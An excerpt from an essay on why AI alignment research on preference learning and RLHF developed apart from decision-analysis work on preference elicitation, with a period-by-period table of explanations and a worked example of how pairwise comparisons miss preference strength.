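| Period | Best-fitting explanation | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | Little contact between the groups | Yudkowsky's invented terms; Muehlhauser's list of other overlapping work | That Yudkowsky hadn't read the elicitation papers |
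| 2011–2015 | Different aims | The "Not really" reply; Christiano's account of ambitious value learning | That the writers would have judged elicitation as they judged preference learning |
| 2016–2017 | Researchers read within their own topic | Academic writers cited reinforcement learning and its inverse, but not elicitation | That they didn't look further, rather than looking and finding nothing useful |
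| 2018–2023 | Simple comparisons and large models worked well enough | The low price of comparisons in 2017; the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed | That other developers made the same calculation |

The entry for 2011 to 2015 is the least secure. Muehlhauser and Helm had the most ambitious aim of anyone in that period, to extrapolate the values of all humanity, yet they were also the ones who recommended research on preferences. So someone could hold that aim and still think the older work worth reading.

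Since 2024 the separation has begun to narrow, mostly where the problem resembles those decision analysts used to study. Zilberstein's group cited Chajewska and Boutilier in a study of heart transplants, and Cousins's group cited Lichtenstein and Slovic in one on kidneys. In both cases there are few relevant considerations, and each answer takes some thought. This suggests that the remaining separation is due more to the fields' different aims than to a lack of contact between them.

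The vocabulary is converging as well. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk by a CIRL co-author, shows that RLHF doesn't always recover people's expected utility. Suppose option A is worth 0.7 to everyone and option B is worth 0.3 to everyone, while option C is worth 1.8 to half of them and nothing to the rest. C has the highest average, 0.9. But everyone prefers A to B, and only half prefer C to A or B, so a model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will rank A first. The comparisons record how many people prefer an option but not how strongly, which a standard gamble was meant to measure.

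If different aims are now the main reason for the separation, papers about assistants for individual users should cite elicitation research more often than papers about humanity's long-term values. Counting the references in the two groups would test this.
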